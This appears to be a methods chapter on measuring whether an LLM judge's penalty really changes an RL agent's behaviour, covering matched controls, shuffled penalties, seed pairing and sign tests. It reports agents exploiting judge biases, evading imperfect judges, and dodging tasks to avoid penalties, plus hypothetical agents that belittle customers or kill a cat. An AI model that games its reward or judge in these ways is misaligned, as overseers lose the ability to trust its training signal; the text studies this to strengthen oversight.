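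The fresh hand labels recommended earlier can reveal such an error. Suppose the judge flags 20% of a support agent's episodes at the start and 2% later, and every flag is correct. Suppose also that people find insults in 1% of the passed episodes at the start and 15% later. The agent's true rate of insults has then fallen from 20.8% to 16.7%, but judging by the flags alone, it would seem to have fallen by 90%. Sorting the labels by subject, such as refunds or technical faults, can also reveal false alarms concentrated in one subject before the agent learns to avoid it.

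The designer has to track task performance beside the penalty rate. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the penalties fell to zero after about 250 steps, but so did the number of correct solutions. Performance also needs a measure that the unwanted behaviour can't improve, which is why they tested their agents with the loophole closed. The most useful comparisons are these:

| Judge's flags | Offences in hand-labelled episodes | Task performance | Likely explanation |
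| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling | Falling | Steady or rising | The behaviour is becoming rarer |
| Falling | Steady or rising | Any | The judge is missing more offences |
| Falling | Falling | Falling | The agent is avoiding the task, or part of it |
| Rising | Steady or falling | Any | The judge is raising more false alarms |

These checks have to continue until training ends. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge in eight settings and tracked the score with and without that bias. The agent began to exploit the bias in six of the settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. A single check at step 100 would have missed most of these cases.

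The training judge's score is a poor guide to when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, that score always peaked at or near the end. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, performance on HealthBench, an outside test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The researchers also found a way to tell, without another judge, whether the agent is still learning to follow the rubric unprompted. They have the agent write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. As long as this difference shrinks, the agent is still learning. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. This method can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

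It's best to write the stopping rule before training, when encouraging results can't bias the decision. For the support agent, the designer might run the second judge every 25 steps and pause training if its flags rise at two checks in a row while the training judge's do not. People would then label 200 passed episodes. Training would stop if they found clearly more insults than in the previous sample, or if task success had fallen by more than an agreed amount. The designer should then go back to a checkpoint from before the two judges' flags diverged, since later checkpoints were trained on the bad verdicts.

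## Building a control run that differs only in the penalty

If hand labels confirm that a support agent belittles far fewer customers after its penalised training than before, the penalty still may not be the cause. The agent has also trained more on the task reward and dealt with new customers. The designer may have restarted it with a different learning rate, which scales each update, or changed another part of the reward at the same time, as Whittingham did between the two rounds with the cat. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of these other changes.

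Comparing a model before and after penalised training can also miss a real effect. Wong and colleagues' language model almost never used its loophole before training, and training without a penalty raised the exploit rate to 79%. A penalty that completely prevented this rise would have kept the rate near zero, so the comparison would have shown almost no change.

The starting figure may be wrong too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers and official or standardised scores for the same models. If a test requires an answer format that the untrained model rarely uses, the starting score will be too low, and training can raise the score just by teaching the format.

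A matched control avoids most of these problems. It starts from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) as the penalised run and gets the same amount and kind of training, but without the penalty. The difference between the two finished agents is an estimate of the penalty's effect.

### Random rewards can improve a model

A control run without any penalty may not show whether the content of the feedback caused a change in the agent, because a reward can change an agent even when it contains no information about what the agent did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in maths. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on the MATH-500 problem set by 29.1 percentage points, while assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4 points.

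Qwen2.5-Math models often write code as part of their reasoning without running it. Training them with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness also raised the share of responses containing such code from 65% to over 90%, although nobody had chosen to reward it. Random penalties could change a target behaviour in the same way.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. They argue that this favours habits that are already common. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which presumably had less useful habits to strengthen.

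Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, and they found gains in Llama and QwQ models as well. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who saw no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to how the models were tested.

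*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that Qwen had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved Qwen steadily.

But memorised problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They took checkpoints from the original training of OLMo 2 7B and trained each one further with either correct or random rewards. Near the start of pre-training on general text, neither kind of reward helped much. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. Shortly afterwards, once training had begun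 on more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

The individual runs varied widely around that average, with four of the eight producing most of the gain. Across the twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that random rewards can help when the prompt draws on abilities that the model already has but uses unreliably. The results vary too much between checkpoints for a designer to predict what random penalties will do to a particular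 agent without testing them on it.

### Continuing from one checkpoint

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the agent on the task reward until it shows the target behaviour, and save a checkpoint.
2. Decide how long the further training will last, which runs to compare and which checkpoint of each run to test.
3. Continue several runs of each kind from the saved checkpoint, changing only the penalty.
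4. Test all the finished agents on the same new starting situations. Count the violations from the true outcomes or from labels by people who don't know which agent they are looking at, and measure task success as well.

All the runs have to start from the same checkpoint, because agents with equal scores can respond differently to training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%.

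The checkpoint has to contain the policy, the critic, the optimiser's state and the current point in any learning rate schedule. Common optimisers, the programs that compute the updates, scale each update using running averages of earlier ones. If only the control loads these averages, the two runs will differ from the first update. A simple check is to run the penalised version with the penalty set to zero and the same training seed as the control. If the software is deterministic, the two agents should be identical.

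The designer has to choose whether to give both runs the same number of steps or the same number of episodes. In 13 million steps, a robot whose episodes average 11.5 steps completes about 1.1 million episodes, while one whose episodes average 20.7 steps completes about 630,000. Matching steps is usually better, because steps determine how much data goes into the updates, but the designer should report both counts. The runs also need the same sequence of starting positions or prompts, so that neither agent gets easier tasks by chance.

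The runs also need the same regularisation, which includes any term that restrains training, such as one that discourages moving too far from the original model or a bonus for keeping actions varied. Automatic reward scaling can still make the runs differ in more than the penalty. If the software divides rewards by their recent spread, penalties that widen the spread will also shrink the task reward. The designer can prevent this by fixing the scale at the checkpoint for every run.

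Unequal tuning can make a weak method look strong. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes a comparison with a method that gives agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents solved a small key-and-door game in 14.8% of episodes when the bonus was 0.1, and in every episode when it was 0.01. A designer who tries ten penalty sizes should therefore tune the control's settings, such as its learning rate, just as carefully.

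Every run also has to use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose the control's true violation rate is 50% throughout, and the designer tests ten of its checkpoints on 100 episodes each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 42% on average. If the designer picks the best checkpoint for the penalised agent and the last one for the control, luck alone could produce an apparent effect of 8 points. The simplest rule is to use the last checkpoint of every run.

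### What each control rules out

No single control covers every alternative explanation:

| Run | What happens to the reward | What the comparison with the judge's penalty shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | No penalty | The effect of the penalty beyond further training |
| Constant reduction | Every episode loses the same amount | Whether lower rewards alone would have had the effect |
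| Shuffled penalty | Penalties of the same number and size fall on episodes chosen at random | Whether it matters which episodes the judge penalises |
| True-label penalty | Every episode with the target behaviour is penalised, and no others | How much the judge's errors matter |

Under GRPO, a control run with a constant reduction is unnecessary because the reduction cancels out within each group. Under PPO, a constant reduction can change behaviour through discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a deduction of 0.5 at the end of an episode lowers the agent's discounted return by 0.45 if the episode lasts 10 steps, but only 0.18 if it lasts 100. This gives the agent an incentive to stall, regardless of the judge's feedback. The constant signal in Tetteh and Fleming's driving task is another reason to run this control.

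The shuffled penalty is the closest imitation of the real one. One way to produce it is to have the judge assess the control's own episodes and then redistribute the penalties among them at random. However, the control doesn't learn to avoid the offence, so it may keep receiving many penalties long after the penalised agent has stopped receiving them.

It's usually better to pair each shuffled run with a real run and copy the real run's penalties. If the judge penalises 30 of the real agent's 100 episodes in an update, the same 30 penalties are given to randomly chosen episodes among the control's 100 in the corresponding update. The number of penalties then declines at the same rate in both runs. With GRPO, the designer should also match the number within each group, because a penalty applied to every attempt in a group cancels out. If the real penalties apply to single steps, a further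 control can keep them in the same episodes but move them to random steps, which tests whether it matters which steps are penalised.

*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) uses a similar control outside reinforcement learning. Zeng and Luo had a language model edit the settings of a program that predicts the effects of protein mutations, and choose how to select the next mutations to measure. In the control, random edits of similar size replaced the language model's. The score for how many of the best mutations the program identified was 0.349 with no edits, 0.359 with random edits and 0.391 with the language model's edits. Random edits therefore produced about a quarter of the improvement that the language model's edits did. On the main measure, how well the program ranked all the mutations, Zeng and Luo detected no advantage for the language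 model's edits over random ones.

A true-label run is possible only where a program or people can establish what happened in every training episode. It is most useful when the judge's penalty fails. If the penalty also fails with true labels, it may be too small or may fall on the wrong actions. If it works with true labels, the problem is probably errors in the judge's labels.

### Working out the effects

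Suppose a support agent belittles the customer in 60% of conversations at the checkpoint. Several runs continue from there, with these average results:

| Run | Conversations in which the agent belittles the customer |
| --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | 60% |
| Task reward only | 50% |
| Shuffled penalty | 45% |
| Judge's penalty | 10% |
| True-label penalty | 4% |

The penalty lowered the rate by 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points compared with the matched run, which used the task reward alone. The before-and-after difference is larger, at 60 − 10 = 50 points, because it includes the 10-point fall that occurred with the task reward alone. Shuffled penalties, which were unrelated to what the agent had said, lowered the rate by another 5 points, perhaps because the added noise weakened a rewarded habit of giving curt replies. Penalising the right conversations therefore accounts for 45 − 10 = 35 points.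 The judge's errors account for the 6-point difference between its penalty and the true-label penalty.

The difference between the penalised run and the control run can also be larger than the before-and-after difference. If the rate had risen to 80% with the task reward alone, the penalty's effect would have been 70 percentage points.

The penalty's effect on task success should also be measured against the control run rather than the checkpoint. Suppose the agent solves the customer's problem in 70% of conversations at the checkpoint, 80% after training on the task reward alone and 70% after training with the judge's penalty. The penalty lowered success by 10 percentage points, but a comparison with the checkpoint would show no change.

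### What the runs cannot share

The runs start out identical but soon generate different data. Once the penalised agent becomes more polite, customers answer it differently, and it learns from conversations that the control never has. The difference between the runs therefore reflects the penalty's total effect, including the effect of this new experience. Designers normally want to know the total effect, but it doesn't show how much of the change came directly from the penalties.

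Training on stored data can partly separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model that learns from it. Mao and colleagues took two OLMo checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, and had each produce a fixed set of answers. They then trained both checkpoints on each set with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average from the earlier checkpoint's answers and 13.7 from its own. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points from its own answers and 2.9 from the later checkpoint's. The gain therefore depended on both the data and the model.

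A designer could similarly give two copies of an agent the same stored conversations, apply the penalties to only one copy, and compare the copies after a few updates. The stored conversations become less representative of the copies' behaviour as the copies change, so this comparison can't replace the full runs.

### The missing runs for the robot and the cat

Whittingham ran two rounds of penalised training and no controls. In the table below, "all good" means the program treats every verdict as favourable. The shuffled run has the same share of bad verdicts as a paired run that uses real verdicts. Each run lasts 13 million steps.

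| Starting policy | Verdicts | Largest deduction for slowness | Reward for running out of time | Done? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First policy | Real | 0.9 | 0.01 | Yes |
| First policy | All good | 0.9 | 0.01 | No |
| First policy | Shuffled | 0.9 | 0.01 | No |
| First policy | True fate of the cat | 0.9 | 0.01 | No |
| After round 1 | Real | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes |
| After round 1 | Real | 0.9 | 0.01 | No |
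| After round 1 | Real | 0.8 | 0.01 | No |
| After round 1 | Real | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| After round 1 | All good | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |

Cat survival rose by 56 points in round 1. If it rose by 6 points in a control run with every verdict set to "good", the effect of the penalty would be 50 points.

The shuffled run would show whether randomly losing rewards makes the robot more cautious. At first, the robot would lose its whole reward in about 61% of episodes, the share the judge flagged under the first policy. On average, this shrinks the reward for every route by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Any change in survival would have to come from noise or weaker learning. A constant reduction would do the same without the noise, so the table leaves it out.

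Basing the penalty on whether the cat actually survived would test the reward model that replaced the judge. If the cat survived much more often under this penalty, the reward model's errors would be limiting the robot's performance.

In round 2, the four runs with real verdicts cover every combination of the old and new reward settings. If the run with both old settings also reached about 97% survival, further training alone would explain the second improvement. The final run, in which every verdict is set to good, would show whether the robot starts killing cats again once the real verdicts stop.

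Doing each missing run once would take about 70 hours on Whittingham's laptop, if each took as long as training the first policy. None would require new calls to GPT-4o-mini. Each trained robot could then be tested from the same 10,000 starting positions while a program counted the dead cats.

### A mouse that learned the corner instead of the cheese

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) reported an early experiment close to this design in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, so the mouse tended to learn to go to the corner, and it failed when the cheese was elsewhere.

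According to the main text, two agents each trained for 75 million steps. One received the game's own reward throughout, which was 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The other received that reward for the first two thirds of training, then one derived from GPT-4's judgements instead.

To build that reward, the researchers showed GPT-4 attempts by the partly trained agent and asked how the agent might fail in new settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and collected 158 attempts. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these attempts, in both orders, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. The agent then continued training in the original mazes.

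The researchers repeated the experiment with the cheese confined to corner regions of ten different sizes. For seven sizes, the agent with the new reward did better than the other agent in tests where the cheese could be anywhere, with the largest improvement at size 4. For the other three, the two agents did about equally well. One of these was size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place, so the agent could not learn from the training mazes to distinguish the cheese from the corner. Both agents still collected the maximum reward in the training mazes.

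If both agents trained for the same number of steps, the control rules out extra training as the explanation. The appendix casts some doubt on whether they did, because it lists 50 million steps for the agent trained only on the game's reward.

The agents' rewards were also based on different information. GPT-4 compared attempts at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, while the control's reward contained no information about such mazes. A program could have labelled the same 158 attempts by whether the mouse reached the cheese, and those labels could have been used to train a reward model for a true-label control. If that control had done as well as the agent trained on GPT-4's feedback, the benefit would have come from the varied mazes, and GPT-4's judgement would have been unnecessary. This is quite plausible, because a program can check exactly whether a path reached the cheese, while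 GPT-4 was only 77% accurate.

Replacing the reward may also have affected the agent regardless of what the new reward favoured, because the size and timing of the reward changed along with its content. Nait El Barj and Sautory believe that the new reward encouraged exploration. Even a meaningless reward might do that if it disrupted the agent's habit of heading for the corner. Training a reward model on shuffled preferences would have tested this. When they gave the old and new rewards equal weight, the agent did no better than the control with regions smaller than 4.

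### A second stage with and without an extra reward

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, ran a more closely matched comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to criticise solutions to maths problems. For the first 600 steps, they rewarded it for correctly judging whether a solution was right. For the next 300, they also rewarded it for useful criticism of wrong solutions. Another copy of the model used the criticism to write eight revisions of the solution, and the extra reward was the share of revisions that were correct.

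The control continued from the same first stage with the same settings but without the extra reward. The table shows how often solutions were correct after one round of criticism and revision.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Second stage without the extra reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Second stage with the extra reward | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |
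| Before-and-after gain, in points | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Matched gain, in points | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The second stage with the extra reward added 3.6 points on average, but only 1.7 remain after subtracting the effect of further training. The extra reward is a bonus, but the same subtraction works for a penalty.

Even with this control, the two runs differ in how much the model can learn from each group of attempts. Tang and colleagues used GRPO with eight criticisms per solution. If all eight correctly call a solution wrong, they earn equal rewards in the control, and the group has no effect on training. With the extra reward, their scores usually differ, so the group changes the policy. Shuffling the revision scores among the eight criticisms would keep this additional training but remove its link to useful advice. The matched gain might partly come from the additional updates, although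 random scores seem unlikely to teach the model to give better advice.

### Matching the cost of improving a reward

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests a method that needs extra episodes before the main training. A language model writes a reward function to add to the task reward. The researchers train an agent on it for 500 episodes, then give the language model the results and a diagnosis of likely faults, and the model revises the function. After up to three such trials, a new agent trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes. The process uses up to 4,500 episodes, so the researchers also give 4,500 to agents without an added reward and to agents trained on the first draft.

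| Task | No added reward, 3,000 episodes | No added reward, 4,500 episodes | First draft, 3,000 episodes | First draft, 4,500 episodes | Revised reward, up to 4,500 episodes in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 58.3% | 57.9% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 12.9% | 31.2% | 54.8% | 86.7% |

In both games, the agent has to find a key and open a door. On KeyCorridor, the revised reward's advantage over the first draft falls from 55.5 to 31.9 points when the total number of episodes, including those spent on revision, is equal. The larger figure is useful for comparing agents that had equal training, because the agent with the revised reward started from scratch after the trials and trained for only 3,000 episodes. The smaller figure is useful for judging whether the episodes spent on revision would have been better spent on training.

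On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents scored 453 with the standard reward after 1,000 episodes and 525 with the revised reward, which used another 600 episodes for trials. Agents that spent all 1,600 episodes training with the standard reward scored 882.

The revision process also gave the language model several attempts at a good reward function. To match this, the researchers had the model write three independent drafts, tried each for 500 episodes and trained an agent on the best. The success rate was 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. With ten runs of each kind, they couldn't establish on either task that revision was better than choosing the best of three drafts.

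In another control, the language model revised its drafts after seeing the success rates but neither the diagnosis nor a list of common faults. Success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%, so much of the benefit came from advice that didn't depend on the trial results.

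## Reading the comparison: repeated runs, uncertainty and what may be concluded

The cat survived in 96.9% of the 10,000 episodes in which Whittingham tested the final robot. The standard error of that figure is the square root of 0.969 × 0.031 / 10,000, or about 0.17 percentage points, so another 10,000 episodes with the same robot would very probably give a result between 96.4% and 97.4%. That precision applies only to this robot. Another robot trained the same way with different random numbers might keep the cat alive 99% of the time, or 90%.

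### Each training run counts once

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to one rat in a maze, and a learning algorithm to a subspecies of rat. Sending the same rat through the maze 10,000 times reveals a lot about that rat but very little about the subspecies.

Suppose the survival rates of robots trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the designer tests one robot for 10,000 episodes, the estimate of the average survival rate has a standard error of 3.0 points, nearly all of it due to differences between robots. Testing ten robots for 1,000 episodes each takes the same number of episodes but reduces the standard error to 0.96 points.

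Differences between runs can easily be mistaken for the effect of a method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of a simulated running robot with identical settings but different random seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). Language models have the same problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error usually quoted for a benchmark score.

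In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They measured this dependence by how much more often a decision changed when filler text replaced all of the reasoning than when the model kept the first half. Three runs with the plain reward scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and three with the bonus scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Each of the six results was statistically significant across the test conversations. But a researcher who ran each version only once could have estimated the effect of the bonus as anywhere from −0.047 to +0.180.

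An average can also hide a few very bad runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of runs of one algorithm did very badly on a simple navigation task. If one training run in twenty likewise produces a support agent that still belittles customers, a designer who does ten runs has a 60% chance of seeing no such failure. Even if all ten runs are good, the true share of bad runs could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. It's therefore worth reporting every run's result, not just the mean.

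Because checkpoints can respond differently to the same training, a claim about the whole method also requires repeating the first stage of training.

### Pairing runs by seed

Suppose five penalised runs of the support agent each have a control run with the same seed:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belittling with task reward only | 62% | 45% | 54% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
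| Belittling with the judge's penalty | 20% | 6% | 15% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Difference, in points | 42 | 39 | 39 | 37 | 43 | 40 |

The rates vary a lot between seeds, but the penalty changes them by a similar amount for each seed. The 95% interval for the penalty's effect is 28 to 52 points if we treat the ten runs as unrelated, and 37 to 43 points if we use the five within-seed differences.

The variance of the average difference over n pairs is

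(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two kinds of run, and ρ is the correlation between runs with the same seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used this to compare two tax policies in a simulated economy with 22 seeds. The correlations were mostly above 0.9. Pairing narrowed the interval for the change in wealth inequality so much that unpaired runs would have needed about 20 times the computation to match it.

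Pairing helps only if ρ is positive, and a negative ρ makes the estimate less precise. A shared seed doesn't guarantee a positive ρ, because once a penalised agent acts differently from its control, the same random numbers apply to different events. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) warns that common training software can give different results even with the same seed. The designer should therefore calculate ρ before relying on pairing.

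### The exact sign test

The simplest test of paired runs uses only the sign of each difference. If the penalty had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. If k pairs remain after excluding those with no difference, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2^(1−k), reached when all the differences have the same sign.

| Pairs with a difference | p-value if all agree | p-value with one exception |
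| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

In a two-sided sign test on runs paired by seed, three seeds can't give a p-value below 0.25, however large the effect. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs if they all differ in the same direction, and at least nine if one goes the other way.

A paired t-test also uses the size of the differences, so it can give a much lower p-value. *PolicyLong* (2026) compares two ways of preparing language models for long texts, using three pairs of runs. The average gain was 1.67 points, and the t-test gave p ≈ 0.004, whereas the sign test would give 0.25. The t-test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and three values are too few to check this. The gain is still convincing here because it was about ten times the variation between runs of either method.

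Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how the number of seeds affects the risk of a wrong conclusion. A more recent guide, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), recommends a pilot with about ten seeds. The designer calculates the standard deviation s of the paired differences and chooses the smallest effect Δ that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

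number of pairs ≈ 7.85 × (s / Δ)²

If s is 10 points, detecting an effect of 10 points takes about 8 pairs, and detecting an effect of 5 points takes about 32. Small samples need a few more pairs.

### A deficit that came from one seed

In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) investigated a result that looked solid until they trained more agents. The agents played Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. A language model had scored 9,954 combinations of board and move in advance. Some agents, based on a small Qwen model, trained with these scores and a reward for winning, while the comparison agents trained with only the reward.

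Over the first three seeds, the agents with the added scores won 65 of 180 games and the comparison agents won 75, a deficit of 5.6 percentage points. A test that treats every game as independent gives p = 0.002. But the differences by seed were −16.7, 0 and 0 points. The whole deficit came from ten games, which were the same game repeated move for move. A sign test on the seeds drops the two ties and gives p = 1.

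Luan and colleagues then trained seven more pairs. The differences were +15.6, 0, +16.7, −16.7, −17.2, 0 and 0 points, and averaged −0.2. The 95% interval for that average runs from about −13 to +12 points, so the result doesn't show that the scores had no effect. With so much variation, detecting a true deficit of 5.6 points would take nearly 50 pairs.

Each of the 14 new agents won either 84 to 87 of its 180 games or 114 to 115. Three of the seven agents with the added scores reached the higher level, as did three of the seven without them. The gap of about 30 games equals the number each agent played against one opponent from one side of the board, so it may come from a single game that an agent repeats and either always wins or always loses. Pairing agents by seed didn't help here either, because the correlation between paired agents was about −0.16.

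A difference that goes the same way in three seeds can also disappear when more are run. When a small network learned the game instead of Qwen, it won exactly one more game in 60 with the added scores than without them in each of the first three seeds. In the next seven, it did better with the scores in two, worse in three and equally well in two.

### Strong influence without benefit

In a separate matched experiment, Luan and colleagues trained small networks with three different rewards. The first rewarded winning. The second added a reward for each move, set by a program with fixed rules rather than by a language model. This added reward was positive for moves such as creating a threat and negative for moves such as missing a win. The third used the same program with every sign reversed. For a given seed, all three networks started with the same weights, and each trained for 20,000 games.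 The table gives wins out of 60.

| Seed | Reward for winning only | With added reward | With added reward reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 27 | 3 |
| Overall win rate | 57.2% | 46.7% | 2.8% |

The sign test gives only p = 0.25 for the damage from the reversed reward, but a fall from 38 wins to 1 is hard to attribute to chance. A paired t-test gives a confidence interval of 30 to 79 points for the loss. For the reward with its original sign, the interval runs from a loss of 34 points to a gain of 13. The experiment therefore found no benefit, although three seeds are too few to rule out a modest one.

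The network received the reversed reward for making bad moves, and it had more opportunities to make them because its training games lasted about 11 of its own moves instead of 7. The original reward may have added little because an agent already learns to avoid such moves from winning and losing. The rules were also faulty because they counted a move as a successful defence if it filled a column where the opponent threatened to win, even when the opponent could still win elsewhere.

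Reversing the penalty is a useful extra control for a judge, but it rewards the unwanted behaviour, so it should be used only in a simulation or on a model that nobody will release. If the reversed penalty doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the penalty is probably too weak or isn't reaching the updates. If it changes the behaviour a lot but the real penalty doesn't help, the problem is more likely to be what the judge penalises.

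The reversed-reward control also needs enough training. In an earlier version with only five updates, the win rate was 32.0% without the added reward, 37.3% with it and 38.7% with it reversed. Those results would have suggested that the direction of the reward hardly mattered.

### Four checks before interpreting a result

Luan and colleagues traced the added scores from the language model to the moves on the board. Their checks work equally well for a penalty:

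1. Did the reward mean what the designer intended? The language model's scores had the right sign for 79.8% of the stored moves, but 16% of avoidable mistakes got a positive score. The first answer key was itself wrong in places, which the researchers discovered when a person reviewed ten cases.

2. Did the reward reach the updates? If a board and move weren't in the table, the agent got no added score. In the first batch, 34.2% of lookups returned a score for the small network and 42.9% for Qwen. The figures for the second batch were 34.5% and 42.7%. Even a successful lookup can return zero. In an older experiment with a different table, 19.7% of lookups found an entry but only 0.9% gave a score other than zero. For a penalty, the designer should log how many episodes the judge assessed and how many lost reward.

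3. Did training optimise the stated objective? The project's documentation described an update that made moves less likely after a worse-than-average result. The logs contradicted this. In all 1,400 updates of the second batch, the weight was positive, between 0.25 and 1.25. Qwen was imitating moves by another program, and a bad result only weakened the imitation. A penalty in such a system could never directly discourage an action. Luan and colleagues then trained three new pairs in which Qwen learned from its own moves. The agents with the added scores won 33 of 60 games, compared with 39 for the others, and the differences by seed were −10, −20 and 0 points.

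4. Did the agent carry out the action it chose? In the game that repeated ten times, Qwen kept choosing a full column. After three attempts, the software substituted another move and overlooked an immediate win. The same fault affected a second agent. Substituting the winning move would have turned 20 recorded losses into wins, raising the total with the added scores from 65 to 85, above the comparison agents' 75.

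The last check reverses the original conclusion for those three seeds, although the trained agents did not change. A designer who had looked only at win rates might have redesigned the reward when the fault was in the software that executed the moves.

### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes that the runs have passed these checks and that the differences are large compared with the variation between seeds.

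| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target behaviour falls under the real penalty, but not under the shuffled penalty or the task reward alone | Penalising the right episodes caused the fall, for this checkpoint and these test situations | Test other checkpoints and new situations |
| It falls equally under real and shuffled penalties | There is no evidence that the judge's choice of episodes mattered | Compare both with the task reward alone, to separate the effect of random penalties from that of further training |
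| It falls together with task success | The agent may simply be doing less | Count the episodes with success and no offence |
| It falls in training situations but not in new ones | The agent learned to avoid the offence only in familiar circumstances | Add varied situations to training, then test on others |
| It falls for some seeds and rises for others | The average doesn't predict what another run will do | Look for the cause of the variation and train more pairs |

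The second row needs narrow intervals. Three seeds without a significant difference are no evidence that two penalties work equally well.

A shuffled control can also exaggerate the real penalty's effect if the shuffled feedback itself does harm. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a language model to refuse to act on an analysis when the evidence didn't support it. The training combined imitation with a reward from a language model judge. In the control, Yin paired claims with the wrong answers.

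| | Before training | Real training | Mismatched answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct refusals of unsupported claims | 25% | 100% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals of sound claims | 8.9% | 1.1% | 91.1% |

The real training beat the control by 95 points on correct refusals, but 20 of those points came from the control's decline. This is why the table's first row also requires a comparison with the task reward alone. We also can't isolate the judge's contribution from Yin's results, because imitation alone had already reached 100%, so the reward could not improve on it.

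When the unwanted behaviour and task success fall together, the agent may have become too incompetent to misbehave. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* raises this possibility for its own agents, which neither cheated nor did the task well after brief training with a learned approval signal. Suppose a penalty cuts a support agent's belittling from 50% of conversations to 5%, but the share in which it solves the problem politely also falls, from 40% to 18%. The penalty looks successful if only belittling is measured, but the fall in polite solutions shows that customers are worse off.

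Whittingham's robot passes this test, since it didn't protect the cat merely by giving up on the fruit. We can calculate limits on how often it reached the fruit with the cat alive from the separate rates of the two outcomes. The first policy did so in at most 37.6% of episodes, because the cat survived no more often than that. The final policy did so in at least 91.0% (96.9 + 94.1 − 100).

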